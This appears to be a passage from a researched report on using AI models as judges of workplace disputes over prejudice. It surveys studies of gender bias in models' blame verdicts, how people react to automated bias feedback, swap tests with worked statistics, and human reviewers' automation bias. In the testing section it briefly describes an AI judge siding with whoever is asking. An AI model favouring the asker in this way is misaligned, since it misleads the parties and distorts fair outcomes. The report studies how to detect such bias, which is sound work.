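| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
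| Gemini-3-Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |

On average, the ten models put the full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women in intimate conflicts, and 6 points more often in public ones, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work. The gap in intimate conflicts ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi-2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao. Replies to men also contained more condemnation and instruction, and replies to women more sympathy. In tests on several versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, neither greater size nor step-by-step reasoning removed the difference.

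The 23-point gap may reflect the partner's gender as well as the writer's, because both change. In the beekeeping story, the man has a girlfriend and the woman has a boyfriend. A model would produce such a gap if it were lenient towards women who do wrong, or if it were harsh towards anyone who wrongs a woman. In the public scenarios, the other person has no stated gender, so the 6-point gap is a cleaner measure of the effect of the writer's gender. The two sets describe different kinds of conflict, so subtracting one gap from the other would not give the effect of the partner's gender.

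The scoring is also open to doubt because Gemini-3-Pro, which scored the replies, was one of the ten models tested. When Si and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to score them instead, the gaps had the same direction in 97.5% of 120 comparisons and were similar in size. But GPT-5.4 was also one of the tested models, and both scorers could share a bias, such as rating a reply as harsher because it mentions a girlfriend.

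More reassuringly, three human raters compared 200 pairs of replies without knowing the writer's gender, and the AI scorer matched their majority judgment about full blame 78% of the time. The direction of the gap is therefore probably real, though its exact size is less certain.

Unequal treatment does not show which treatment was wrong. The writer is at fault in every scenario, so the models may have judged the men correctly and let the women off too lightly. If a developer closed the gap by making replies to men gentler, the models would treat men and women equally but excuse more misconduct.

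### Separating the two people in a dispute

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, October 2026) varies each person's gender separately in 11,270 disputes from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used. GPT-4o rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of the writer's gender and the other person's. Four models then decided whether the writer was at fault, alone or with others.

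The paper reports its results mainly as odds ratios. If *p* is the probability that a model blames the writer, the odds of blame are *p*/(1 − *p*). An odds ratio below 1 means a change makes blame less likely, and one above 1 means it makes blame more likely. The table also shows the net change in verdicts per 100 comparisons.

| Model | Odds ratio, writer becomes a woman | Odds ratio, other person becomes a woman | Net change in blame per 100, writer | Net change in blame per 100, other person |
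|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.74 | 3.46 | −0.9 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 9.19 | −1.6 | +8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | 8.08 | −1.0 | +3.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.91 | 2.72 | −1.1 | +9.4 |

All four models were somewhat more lenient when the writer was a woman. They changed their verdicts much more when the *other* person was a woman, even though they were not judging that person.

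GPT-5 mini's odds ratio of 9.19 does not mean that it blamed nine times as many people. Among male writers, it blamed 14% when the other person was a man and 23% when the other person was a woman. The ratio describes what happens to a particular dispute:

*p*′/(1 − *p*′) = 9.19 × *p*/(1 − *p*),

where *p*′ is the new probability of blame. If GPT-5 mini had a 30% chance of blaming the writer, making the other person a woman would raise that to about 80%. If the chance was one in 10,000, it would rise to about nine in 10,000, and the verdict would almost never change. Most disputes looked clear to the model, so a very large odds ratio changed relatively few verdicts. Qwen had the smallest odds ratio of the four for the other person's gender, but the largest change in verdicts, because more of its decisions were close.

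Some of the changes were random, since GPT-5 mini gave its most common verdict in only 90% to 93% of repeated runs on the same text. But random changes should go in both directions about equally often. In 2,263 of 22,532 comparisons, GPT-5 mini blamed the writer when the other person was a woman but not when the other person was a man. The reverse happened 447 times. The difference of 1,816 verdicts, or a net 8.1 per 100 comparisons, is the evidence of bias.

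In one of the disputes, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted the degree was worth the cost. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend.

Changing the partner's gender in that story also turns a gay couple into a straight one, and a model might have different expectations of each. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 disputes with no romantic relationship. Making the other person a woman still raised the odds of blame in all four models, by factors of about 2 to 4. The leniency towards women writers remained clear in three models and fell just short of statistical significance in Qwen. Romance seems to explain only part of the pattern.

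GAMA-Bench's intimate scenarios compare a man who has wronged a woman with a woman who has wronged a man. In the same comparison on the Reddit disputes, GPT-5 mini blamed the man 23% of the time and the woman 13%. Changing only the writer's gender accounted for one or two percentage points of that difference. Much of the gap between men and women in GAMA-Bench's intimate scenarios may therefore come from harsher treatment of people who wrong women, though the two studies used different models and kinds of stories.

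The gender swap changed how the models interpreted the facts as well as whom they blamed. Sharma and colleagues had them rate the other person on scales from 1 to 10. In the same conflict, the models rated a woman as more reasonable, more deserving of sympathy and less responsible than a man, mostly by 0.3 to 0.6 points. These differences are small, but they could change the verdict in a close case, and the explanation could still sound sensible on its own.

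A man who reported a colleague's remark could therefore lose a case that a woman would win with the same evidence. Neither study varied anyone's race, so they don't show whether the Nigerian colleague's complaint would do better or worse than the same complaint from a white coworker. A model that sides with women in quarrels may also still miss insults against them. Wang and Song found that Tencent's Hy4 missed more hate speech about women than about other groups.

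### When identity should count

Removing all information about identity would prevent some of these errors, but it would also remove evidence of how a word is meant, since the same word can attack a group or express pride in belonging to it. HateCheck contains both "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". Sabadin and colleagues report that four older systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of such reclaimed uses.

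The wording of those two sentences is enough to tell pride from insult, so a judge need not know who wrote them. A greeting that contains a slur is harder to judge, because it may be affectionate between two Black friends but would probably be an insult from a white manager. Prominent drag queens on Twitter, who often tease one another with mock insults, faced a similar problem. Sabadin and colleagues describe a study in which a toxicity service rated many of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. A judge who knew the community's habits would have had a better chance of recognizing the teasing.

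One possible rule is that a judge should consider identity when it affects what the words mean or do in that setting, as with a reclaimed slur, but ignore it when it affects only what the judge expects from that kind of person. By this rule, the models in the Zurich study were wrong to mark down the statement on Taiwan, because an argument for independence is equally good or bad whoever makes it.

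The rule doesn't settle every case. Members of a group disagree about reclaimed slurs, so a Black employee may still be offended when another Black employee uses one. An AI judge may also be unable to check who someone is. If it relies on what the writer says, anyone can claim to belong to the group. If it guesses from dialect, it will sometimes guess wrong, and it may apply the prejudices that Hofmann and colleagues found.

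Unequal power also matters because it changes what a remark can do to someone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". An older sibling might send it about a surprise present, but from an unknown adult it could be an attempt to isolate the child. The judge needs to know the relationship between the two people, which it can't infer from their race or gender.

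Someone might still think gender is relevant because men's misconduct towards women is more dangerous on average. Of the five kinds of intimate conflict in GAMA-Bench, minor violence had the largest gender gap in how serious the replies made the conduct sound, which fits this argument. But it had the smallest gap in full blame, at 19 points, while invasion of privacy had the largest, at 26. Physical danger cannot easily explain why a man who invades his partner's privacy gets so much more of the blame than a woman who does the same.

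MacKinnon's objection to equal treatment of unequal parties applies here too, since a woman may have less money or authority than the man she is in conflict with. An AI judge can account for this by asking who controls the money or who supervises whom. Those facts would also count in favor of a man who depended on his girlfriend's income, whereas a general sympathy for women would work against him.

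The relevant facts about the remark on the late shift would include whether its writer manages the Nigerian colleague and whether the colleague has objected to similar remarks before. If the employer also wants group membership to count, for example by letting people use a reclaimed word among themselves, it can write that exception into its policy. Both employees could then argue about whether the exception applies, which they could not do if the software adjusted its verdicts without anyone knowing.

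## Whether people accept automated feedback on their own bias

Suppose the employer's AI correctly flags the late-shift remark to its writer as stereotyping Nigerians. The writer might apologize and choose words more carefully next time, or might conclude that the software is broken. Even accurate feedback will do little for the Nigerian colleague if the people who receive it dismiss it.

Some researchers expect people to take criticism better from a machine because they worry less about being judged by it. Almost no experiments seem to have tested this with accusations of prejudice. The closest studies suggest that people find a rebuke from a machine less appropriate than one from a person.

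### Why people defend themselves

People want to be moral and to look moral to others. *Overcoming the threat of anti-bias interventions* explains that evidence that they have treated someone unfairly threatens their self-image, and they may respond by blaming the victim or justifying what they did. *Defensiveness Against Intergroup Biases Across Adulthood* (Beatty and Hill, 2023), a study of 303 white US adults, found that they were more defensive about negative feedback on their biases towards other groups than about feedback on other aspects of themselves. A doctor who welcomes automated feedback on interviewing technique might therefore reject feedback on prejudice from the same software.

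People often respond to feedback on their own bias by questioning the test. *Internal conflict and prejudice-regulation* reports two studies, with 507 people in total, in which those who received feedback on their implicit bias rated the test as less valid, credible and objective than those who received none. Tests of implicit bias usually run on a computer, which suggests that people doubt an unwelcome score even when they can't blame it on someone's grudge against them. The studies compared feedback with no feedback, so they can't show whether people would have resisted a human accuser more.

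In *Learning about Bias* (2019), a study of 717 people, participants were less defensive and more aware of their bias if they had judged the test's credibility before seeing their result. An employer could similarly let staff test an AI judge on invented remarks before it rates their own messages. An employee who had already called its ratings sensible would find it harder to dismiss a bad result.

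A charge of prejudice also damages a person's reputation. *The Upside of Acknowledging* describes an experiment in which observers thought a white man less moral and less respectable when another white person had confronted him about his racist remarks than when nobody had. A private message from software would spare the writer that embarrassment, but so would a private word from a manager. Some of the software's supposed advantage therefore comes from privacy.

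### Less fear of judgment

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument for machine feedback in more detail. People hold things back from one another because they fear disapproval or retaliation. A chatbot has no social standing, so people can admit to bad behaviour without losing face, and should be less defensive as a result.

Most of the evidence for this concerns what people are willing to disclose. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people told virtual humans more about their mental health than they told real ones. It also cites an analysis of 39 studies in which people disclosed more personal information in computer questionnaires than in face-to-face interviews.

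Someone may confess to a machine because its opinion doesn't matter, and ignore its criticism for the same reason. This seems to have happened in an earlier study that Houtti and colleagues describe. People liked talking to an AI agent about their frustrations with meetings, but the agent had no effect on colleagues who talked too much.

People notice their biases more readily in an algorithm's decisions than in their own, so a machine might also help by showing them their own behaviour from the outside. A summary of an employee's past messages might do this, but the employee could then blame the software for the pattern it shows.

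### A rebuke from a person or from an AI

A direct test would have people make a prejudiced remark and then receive an identical rebuke from either a person or an AI. Researchers would measure how defensive people became and whether they made such remarks again.

Rauber, Barros and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI be an ally against immoral behavior and general incivility?*, came closest to testing whether people accept automated feedback on their own bias. In three experiments, with settings such as work performance and poor customer service, they varied whether a human or an AI confronted someone about bad behaviour, and whether participants were the person confronted or an observer. Participants thought AI had less moral agency than humans, roughly the capacity to act on a sense of right and wrong, and therefore considered its feedback less appropriate. This mattered more to the people confronted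 than to observers.

*Can chatbots be allies against prejudice and general incivility?*, a short summary of what appears to be the same research, reports that observers found a chatbot's rebuke as appropriate as a human's. The bystanders in the experiments on removing hate speech also showed little aversion to AI.

These results count against the idea that people prefer a machine because it can't judge them. The people being rebuked should have been the most relieved to hear from a chatbot, but they were the ones who objected to it. However, the experiments covered incivility in general, including rudeness unrelated to anyone's group. They also measured how appropriate the rebuke seemed, and someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't criticize them can still take more care next time.

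Choi and Chao found that people who lost a dispute thought an AI's decision fairer than a manager's, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2026) reports that people are less inclined to appeal a negative decision when an AI made it. This acceptance may not extend to moral criticism. An employee can accept that software applied the bonus rules correctly without granting it any moral authority, but if it tells them "You demeaned your colleague", they may ask what gives a program the right to say so. If so, an AI judge might do better to tell the writer which rule the message broke and leave the moral criticism to a person.

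A machine's persona can also provoke hostility. In *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?*, Beatrys and Peruzzo (2025) studied reactions to a Brazilian bank's advertising campaign in which a virtual assistant with a feminine persona talked back to users who harassed it. Many commenters mocked or attacked the campaign, apparently because they expected a female assistant to be docile. The commenters were not being rebuked for their own behaviour, but their comments suggest that prejudices about who may criticize whom extend to a machine with a woman's name and manner.

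Similarly, *Echoes of Discord* (2025) reports that few studies have examined how counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful posts, affects the people who posted the hate. It also reports that the effect of machine-written replies on social media is unknown.

### Chatbots and toxic Reddit users

Foote and colleagues tested private conversations instead of public replies, and measured what people did afterwards. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities. They invited users to talk to a chatbot if moderators or automatic filters had removed one of their comments and Google's Perspective API had rated it toxic. The 893 participants were unpaid. A control group agreed to take part but never talked to a chatbot.

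Toxicity is a broader category than prejudice and includes insults and threats unrelated to the target's race, sex or religion, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people who make prejudiced remarks. One participant in the group chat came close to making such a remark, calling another user stupid along with a word for that person's nationality. Without calling the participant prejudiced, the chatbot replied that name-calling and derogatory language were not productive or respectful, then offered to suggest better ways to raise the concern. The participant accepted enthusiastically.

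At first, the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment. Many participants became defensive, and some found the chatbots condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbots more casual and had them open with a broader question, either about what makes online conversations productive or about something the user had done online and was not proud of. They also changed the invitation to focus on the person's general behavior on Reddit instead of the removed comment.

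| | First wave: the removed comment | Second wave: behaviour in general |
|---|---|---|
| Invited users who took part | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with some hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with some self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

Across both waves, about 21% of conversations included self-reflection, and about the same share included hostility. The gentler approach has much better results in the table, but some of the improvement may come from who agreed to talk. The two waves attracted different people, and users who ignored the broader invitation might have been the most likely to become hostile.

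The complaints about condescension weaken the claim that people do not feel judged by machines. Foote and colleagues report that participants who felt judged by the chatbot often became hostile or left. Participants tended to resist reminders of community rules and stories about other people's experiences, though both can work well between humans. Some also complained that the chatbot lacked context from the exchange that justified their comment, as someone accused by a human moderator might.

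The conversations had no measurable effect on later behaviour. The researchers compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. People who had talked to a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group in average toxicity, in their share of toxic comments, or in whether moderators removed another comment. In the second wave, Reddit was also about as likely to suspend their accounts as those of the control group.

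One explanation is that those who had good conversations rarely posted toxic comments anyway, which left little room for improvement. People with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Another explanation is that participants said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Some may have been sincere but unable to change a habit, since many already knew their behaviour was wrong. Self-reflection in the conversation did not predict whether someone's behaviour would improve.

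The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models might hold better conversations. That may not help people who know they are being abusive and do it anyway, but it could help more with prejudice, where the speaker often doesn't see the problem. The experiment didn't have human moderators hold the same conversations, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

### Criticizing, persuading and practising

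Wording affects how people take advice from a machine on less sensitive subjects. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined making choices such as eating a large pizza or watering plants with a hose, and a chatbot then corrected them. They felt more reactance (the urge to resist a threat to one's freedom) when it told them flatly what they should not do than when it made a polite suggestion. The polite version was also the most persuasive, although people found it dull.

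An AI judge could do the same by suggesting that the writer describe what happened on the late shift without mentioning nationality. This would probably annoy the writer less than "Your message is prejudiced", but the writer might take it for advice on style and never learn why the message hurt anyone. The Nigerian colleague could reasonably feel that the company had avoided the issue.

Some systems try to reduce prejudice without accusing the user. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o talk with participants about transgender rights and adapt each conversation to the participant's moral outlook. In a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is recorded in advance), the conversations significantly increased support for those rights.

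Taheri, El Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *I followed what felt right, not what I was told*, had people practise instead. Some of their 160 participants chatted with a disabled character played by a language model, while others only read about ableism, which is prejudice against disabled people. In some chats, an AI coach privately suggested either inclusive or biased replies. Before and after, participants rated short scenes, half ableist and half neutral.

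Participants who chatted generally became better at recognizing ableism than those who read. Biased suggestions helped participants tell ableist scenes from neutral ones but also made them judge scenes more negatively overall. Many rejected the biased suggestions as inappropriate and used the inclusive ones as a guide. However, participants were judging other people's behaviour, and it is easier to recognize an insult in a story than to admit to having made one.

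Direct criticism can change what people say, at least in the short term, so avoiding the accusation isn't always better. UCLA Anderson Review's *Confront on One Prejudice — and Reduce Overall Bigotry* describes three studies in which white participants who were reprimanded for using a negative stereotype about Black people later expressed less bias, including towards Latino people and women. The missing experiment would test whether criticism from an AI works as well.

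### What clinicians would accept

Researchers have asked doctors and nurses in more detail than most professions what automated feedback on bias they would accept. In *Designing Communication Feedback Systems To Reduce Healthcare Providers' Implicit Biases*, Bascom, Casanova-Perez and colleagues (2024) showed mock-ups of three tools to 24 primary care providers, six at a time, and revised the designs after each round. One tool was a dashboard of measures such as talking time and interruptions. Another gave signals during the visit, such as through a smartwatch or a change in the room's lighting. The third helped providers reflect after visits, at first with video clips and in later versions with a page of short tips. Nearly all the providers preferred the dashboard.

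| What clinicians wanted or feared | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Hesitant about signals during a visit | 20 |
| Worried about finding time to use the tools | 20 |
| Wanted practical advice based on their own behaviour | 19 |
| Wanted evidence that the measures were accurate and meaningful | 16 |
| Wanted comparisons between groups of patients | 14 |
| Wanted comparisons with other clinicians | 9 |

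The clinicians' main doubt about the measures was that the numbers didn't show the reasons behind them. "Not all interruptions are bad," one clinician said, because interrupting may be the only way to get the necessary information in a 15-minute visit. Another found it ironic that clinicians would have to look away from the patient at a watch telling them to look at the patient more. Some also feared that supervisors or insurers would use the results to punish them.

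The clinicians whom Dirks and colleagues interviewed had similar worries. One predicted that the feedback would "take shots at people's egos" and make them resent whoever had called them out. Others wanted it to be private and free of penalties, and one wanted to discuss automated results with another person. But one clinician pointed out that when someone challenges bias in public, everyone else hears it too, and private feedback loses that benefit.

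Counts of interruptions were probably easier to accept than a label of bias because they describe conduct and leave the clinician to interpret it. A clinician can check a count against a recording and offer an innocent explanation, which the label "biased" rules out. One clinician in Bascom and colleagues' study imagined how a dashboard might shift their thinking from a group of patients being hard to counsel to "the way I relate to them". The clinician would still be acknowledging a bias, but would have worked it out without being called biased by a machine.

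This is an inference from what clinicians said, since neither study asked them to compare a measure with a label. The mock-ups also contained invented data, and a clinician can more easily welcome a chart of somebody else's interruptions than one showing that they interrupt their own Black patients more often. Clinicians in the study generally considered themselves objective, so such a result might have shocked them.

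Comparisons between patient groups also raise the question of bias again. A large difference between Black and white patients may be much stronger evidence of prejudice than a single interruption, but it may also have another cause. One clinician suggested that visits with patients of colour could run longer because those patients had more illnesses. A dashboard that showed only the gap would not explain it, and one that called the gap bias might be wrong.

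Working versions of such tools now exist. *Artificial intelligence-generated feedback on social signals in patient–provider communication* (2024) describes software that detects signals such as dominance in recordings of primary care visits. *ConverSense*, a web tool, scores dominance, interactivity, engagement and warmth from conversation audio. Clinicians who tried it saw its value but needed to know what was happening in the visit when a score changed.

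*Toward Automated Detection of Biased Social Signals* (2024) found that, across 782 visits, clinicians showed more warmth, engagement and attentiveness towards white patients than towards others. This is a serious finding about the group, but it doesn't identify which clinicians treated patients differently, so an individual doctor could accept it and assume that colleagues were responsible.

Health workers seem fairly comfortable with AI feedback on their skills. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, most mental health staff found comments on their technique accurate and helpful. Novice counsellors in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) used an AI's comments to check whether their replies conveyed what they intended. They rejected comments that did not fit the conversation, and some noticed that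 the advice contradicted itself. They were probably judging the quality of the feedback, since nobody had accused them of anything. When the feedback is about prejudice, an employer would find it harder to tell a justified objection from a defensive one.

### Passing on a colleague's criticism

Houtti and colleagues built a chatbot, Emily, that collected criticism from people after a meeting and passed it on anonymously before the next one, rather than having an AI decide who had behaved badly. They hoped this would make colleagues more candid, since people often avoid giving criticism for fear of harming a relationship. They also thought people might trust this criticism more than an AI's own conclusions. Users of an earlier tool that analysed their behaviour in meetings had become more aware of their habits but distrusted the feedback that AI had inferred.

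Emily used the induced hypocrisy procedure. It asked people to choose a goal based on the feedback, such as making room for others to speak, and then to recall a time when they had not met it. The discomfort of noticing the inconsistency is supposed to motivate them to change. A chatbot could ask the writer of the chat remark whether colleagues should judge one another by nationality, then ask for a time when the writer had done so, so that the accusation would have to come from the writer.

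In a laboratory study of 28 people in seven groups, speaking time became more balanced and meetings improved. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than a questionnaire would be, but the groups were small and the fault being corrected was talking too much, which is less shameful than prejudice.

Emily worked less well at a small consulting firm, where ten people used it in their regular meetings. They couldn't judge how credible the criticism was without knowing who had made it. They also didn't want to disturb the hierarchy and relationships in their teams, so they mostly used Emily to reflect on their own conduct in private.

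A complaint about prejudice would make the problem with anonymity worse. On a team with only one or two Nigerian members, the writer will easily guess who objected to the remark. If the team is large enough to hide the complainant, the writer can tell themselves the objection came from someone who always complains.

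## How to test whether trust in an AI judge is justified

An employee who rejects an AI's finding of prejudice may be defensive or may have noticed a real fault in the system. Neither that reaction nor the satisfaction of a colleague who won the dispute shows which is true. Trust is justified when it matches how well the system performs on the kind of case at hand, so the employer has to test the system on such cases.

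### Six checks

An employer can test the system for three of the four senses of neutrality: having no stake in the outcome, applying a rule evenly, and using a standard that people can accept. The fourth, perceived neutrality, depends on what people think of the system, so the employer can measure it only by surveying them, and can then compare their answers with the test results.

| Check | How to carry it out | What a failure means |
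|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Show staff the written rule, with examples, before any dispute | Nobody can say whether a verdict is correct |
| Accuracy | Compare the AI's verdicts with those of people who applied the same rule carefully | The AI does not follow its own standard |
| Even application | Change only who the people are | The AI protects or excuses some groups more than others |
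| Stability | Submit the same text several times | The verdict depends partly on luck |
| Independence from the asker | Submit the same dispute as each party would tell it | The AI sides with whoever is asking |
| Route of appeal | Count how often appeals reverse wrong verdicts | Known mistakes stay in force |

The standard has to be set before testing because an accuracy figure means little without it. Girón and colleagues cite research in which adding or removing parts of a definition of hate speech substantially changed models' verdicts, so an employer that rewrites its policy has to repeat the tests. It could choose the policy by a procedure such as maximum equal approval, but the tests would show only whether the AI follows the policy, not whether the policy is right.

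The accuracy check should use test messages that resemble the ones staff write. Girón and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one collection of posts often did well on similar posts but much worse on other collections, so a vendor's published score may not hold for a support team's chat. The employer should count missed insults and false alarms separately for each group. It should also note where careful human raters disagree about what the policy requires, since the AI cannot be right or wrong about a case the policy leaves open.

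To check whether an AI judge favours whoever is asking, a tester can describe each of 100 disputes twice, with the same facts but a different person as "I". Suppose a chatbot finds the first person not at fault in 80 disputes when that person asks, and the second not at fault in 60 when the second asks (invented numbers). It must then have told both people they were not at fault in at least 40 disputes. The tester can check for bias towards the employer in the same way, by adding that the accused is a senior manager, or that a finding of prejudice could lead to a lawsuit, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

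### A worked swap test

In a hypothetical test, a company writes 400 remarks that its policy forbids, each in one version about Nigerians and another about Poles. Its AI judge then evaluates all 800 texts.

| | AI flags the remark about Poles | AI passes the remark about Poles |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags the remark about Nigerians | 300 pairs | 12 pairs |
| AI passes the remark about Nigerians | 36 pairs | 52 pairs |

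The verdict flips in 48 of the 400 pairs, a flip rate of 12%. In 36 of those pairs, the AI catches the insult only when it is about Poles, and in the other 12, only when it is about Nigerians. Overall, the AI catches 84% of the insults to Poles and 78% of the same insults to Nigerians, a net gap of (36 − 12)/400, or 6 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily produce such a gap. It ignores the 352 pairs with matching verdicts, because they do not favour either group. If the AI treated the groups alike, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and about 24 would go against each group. The test statistic is

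(36 − 12)² / (36 + 12) = 576/48 = 12.

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about five times in 10,000 (*p* ≈ 0.0005). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.7 to 9.3 points, so the company can be fairly sure that the AI protects Nigerians less well, but the size of the gap remains uncertain.

With only 100 pairs and the same proportions, the flips would split 9 to 3. The statistic would be 3 and *p* about 0.08, which many researchers would report as no significant difference. A small test that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that the AI is unbiased. Testing many groups, on the other hand, can make an unbiased AI look biased. Ten nationalities make 45 comparisons, and about two of them would have a *p* below 0.05 by chance even if the AI treated every nationality the same.

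Some of the 48 flips may have nothing to do with nationality. To find out how often verdicts change when the text doesn't, the company has the AI judge 400 unchanged texts twice. If 32 verdicts (8%) change, instability could account for much of the 12% flip rate, but it would not explain the 36-to-12 split.

If the 48 flips had split 25 to 23, the statistic would be less than 0.1, showing no sign of bias against either group. The AI would still be unreliable, and an employee whose case was close could reasonably object that another run might have cleared them. The company should therefore report the flip rate together with the net gap and the rate of change on identical texts.

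### What the swap test misses

An AI that accepts every stereotype that doesn't contain a slur would give each remark the same verdict whether it named Nigerians or Poles. Its flip rate would be zero, but it would protect neither group from those stereotypes. Only the accuracy check would reveal this, and only if the people who labelled the test messages recognised such stereotypes as prejudiced.

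The swap test also assumes that changing the identity doesn't change the meaning. But a judge that gave two speakers different verdicts on the same reclaimed slur might be right. A sentence can also carry a stereotype about one group and none about another. For example, saying that a Nigerian coworker on the late shift must be running an email scam draws on a familiar stereotype, while saying it of a Polish coworker does not.

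Some hateful messages contain no group name to swap. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" beside a juice box emoji. The juice box stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". If a tester replaced it with a coffee cup, the message would lose its meaning, so a different verdict would not be evidence of bias. To test an AI judge on coded insults like this, an employer needs examples from people who know the codes, and new examples as the codes change.

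### Remedies short of human review

Hiding identities can remove one source of bias, but it is less effective than it looks. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) describes the "proxy problem", in which seemingly innocent details stand in for the ones removed. Dialect, for example, can stand in for a missing name. The employer can measure the effect of hiding names by repeating the swap test on the edited texts. If the gap is still 6 points, hiding names has made the process look fairer without making it fairer.

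A written policy gives both employees something to argue from, which is an improvement even if the verdicts stay the same. But the AI may still apply the policy unevenly. In Wang and Song's audit, most of one model's gap on insults to women remained even with a definition that named sex as a protected characteristic.

Combining several models helps mainly when their errors are independent. If three models each make independent errors 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But models often make related errors. All ten models in GAMA-Bench put the full blame on men more often than on women in intimate conflicts, so a vote among them would probably do the same, and the result would have the added authority of a majority. Disagreement between models may be more useful, because it can identify doubtful cases for a person to examine.

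Explanations improve fairness when someone can use them to find a mistake and reverse the verdict. An explanation that only sounds sensible can do harm because it may not describe how the model reached its verdict. Anything that gives people a sense of control calls for the same caution. Molina and Sundar's participants trusted an AI more when they could add words to its word list, but the added words may not have improved its decisions.

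### Reviewers who check a biased algorithm

Many employers and platforms rely on a person to catch the AI's errors. That person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, or selective adherence, the tendency to follow a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes about a group. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which participants were significantly more likely to rely on an algorithm when it gave a negative assessment of people from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The participants did not defer to the algorithm in general.

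For an AI judge, this would mean that reviewers correct the errors that seem wrong to them and leave those that match their own prejudices. Human review would then make verdicts more accurate for some groups than for others.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested whether people notice when an algorithm is biased. They had 260 German speakers, most with no experience in human resources, help fill two jobs. For each job, participants saw eight male applicants with photos, names, qualifications and a score that supposedly came from an algorithm. They could change the scores. For half the participants, applicants with a Turkish background scored about 10% lower than equally qualified Germans and never reached the final selection.

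Only 54 of the 130 people who used the biased algorithm later said it had favoured Germans. Even that figure may overstate how many noticed the bias, because 15 of the 130 who used the fair version also said it had favoured Germans.

Participants who noticed the biased algorithm's open discrimination rated its fairness at 2.44 out of 5 on average. Those who missed it gave 3.80, close to the 3.67 that other participants gave the fair algorithm. A reviewer's confidence in an AI judge is therefore poor evidence that the AI is fair.

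Participants did partly correct the biased scores. They made more changes to the biased scores than to the fair ones, and for the manager's job they raised one Turkish applicant's score by an average of 4.7 points and the other's by 0.7. They also tended to lower the German applicants' scores. But people who made more changes were no more likely to report the bias. A reviewer can apparently correct individual scores without recognizing the pattern, and then nobody tells the developer to fix it.

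The evidence for selective adherence in this experiment is weak. Of six correlations between participants' attitudes and how much they changed the scores, only one was statistically significant. People with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to report a bias in favour of Germans, but those feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. That analysis also included the participants whose algorithm was fair, so they had no such bias to notice.

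### Reviewers who favour the stronger party

Reviewers can be biased even when the algorithm is not. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied this using 100 real disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. They added one cue at a time to either side's statement, such as a reference to the platform's rules or a threat to complain. Fifty people in China each judged 70 cases. Half worked alone, and half also saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

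Five of the ten cues moved people who worked alone towards the business. The "AI" suggestions weakened most of these effects but not all:

| Cue added to a statement | Judging alone | With "AI" suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of bad consequences | Favours the business | Weaker |
| Offer or demand of compensation | Favours the business | Weaker |
| Technical language | Favours the business | No longer significant |
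| Extra length | Favours the business | Weaker |
| Appeal to rules | Favours the business | Stronger |
| Link to an outside source | No significant effect | Favours the business |

For several cues, people's judgments shifted towards the business even when the cue was in the customer's statement. Interviews suggest this was because participants thought a business that used technical terms was explaining itself, but a customer who used them was showing off. They also took an offer of compensation as a sign of sincerity, but a request for it as opportunism.

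If reviewers at work behave similarly, a manager accused of stereotyping Nigerians could gain by citing the code of conduct, while a junior colleague who cited it might seem to be exaggerating. This is an extrapolation, because the disputes in the study were about things like bread and hotel rooms.

The suggestions made people trust some claims too much. One participant found the added links more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although the links led nowhere and nobody had verified anything. Another reasoned that a rule must be reliable because the AI had cited it. Suggestions that gave reasons against one side moved people towards the customer, while those that gave reasons in favour of a side had no significant effect.

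The experiment cannot show that a real AI would reduce reviewers' bias, because researchers wrote the suggestions from the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's volunteer moderators. They based each suggestion on the original dispute and kept its verdict the same after they added a cue to the statement. The cue therefore could not affect the advice, so the advice could easily move people back towards their original judgment. A language model that read the altered statement might be influenced by the cue too.

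The exact effect sizes are also uncertain, because the sample was small and the paper reports the same test statistic, 4.375, for three different effects, which looks like a copying error.

Li and colleagues recommend calling the parties "Subject A" and "Subject B" and presenting both statements in the same format. This might help a reviewer who defers to managers. But a dispute over prejudice depends on the exact words and on who has power over whom, and a standardized summary could remove both.

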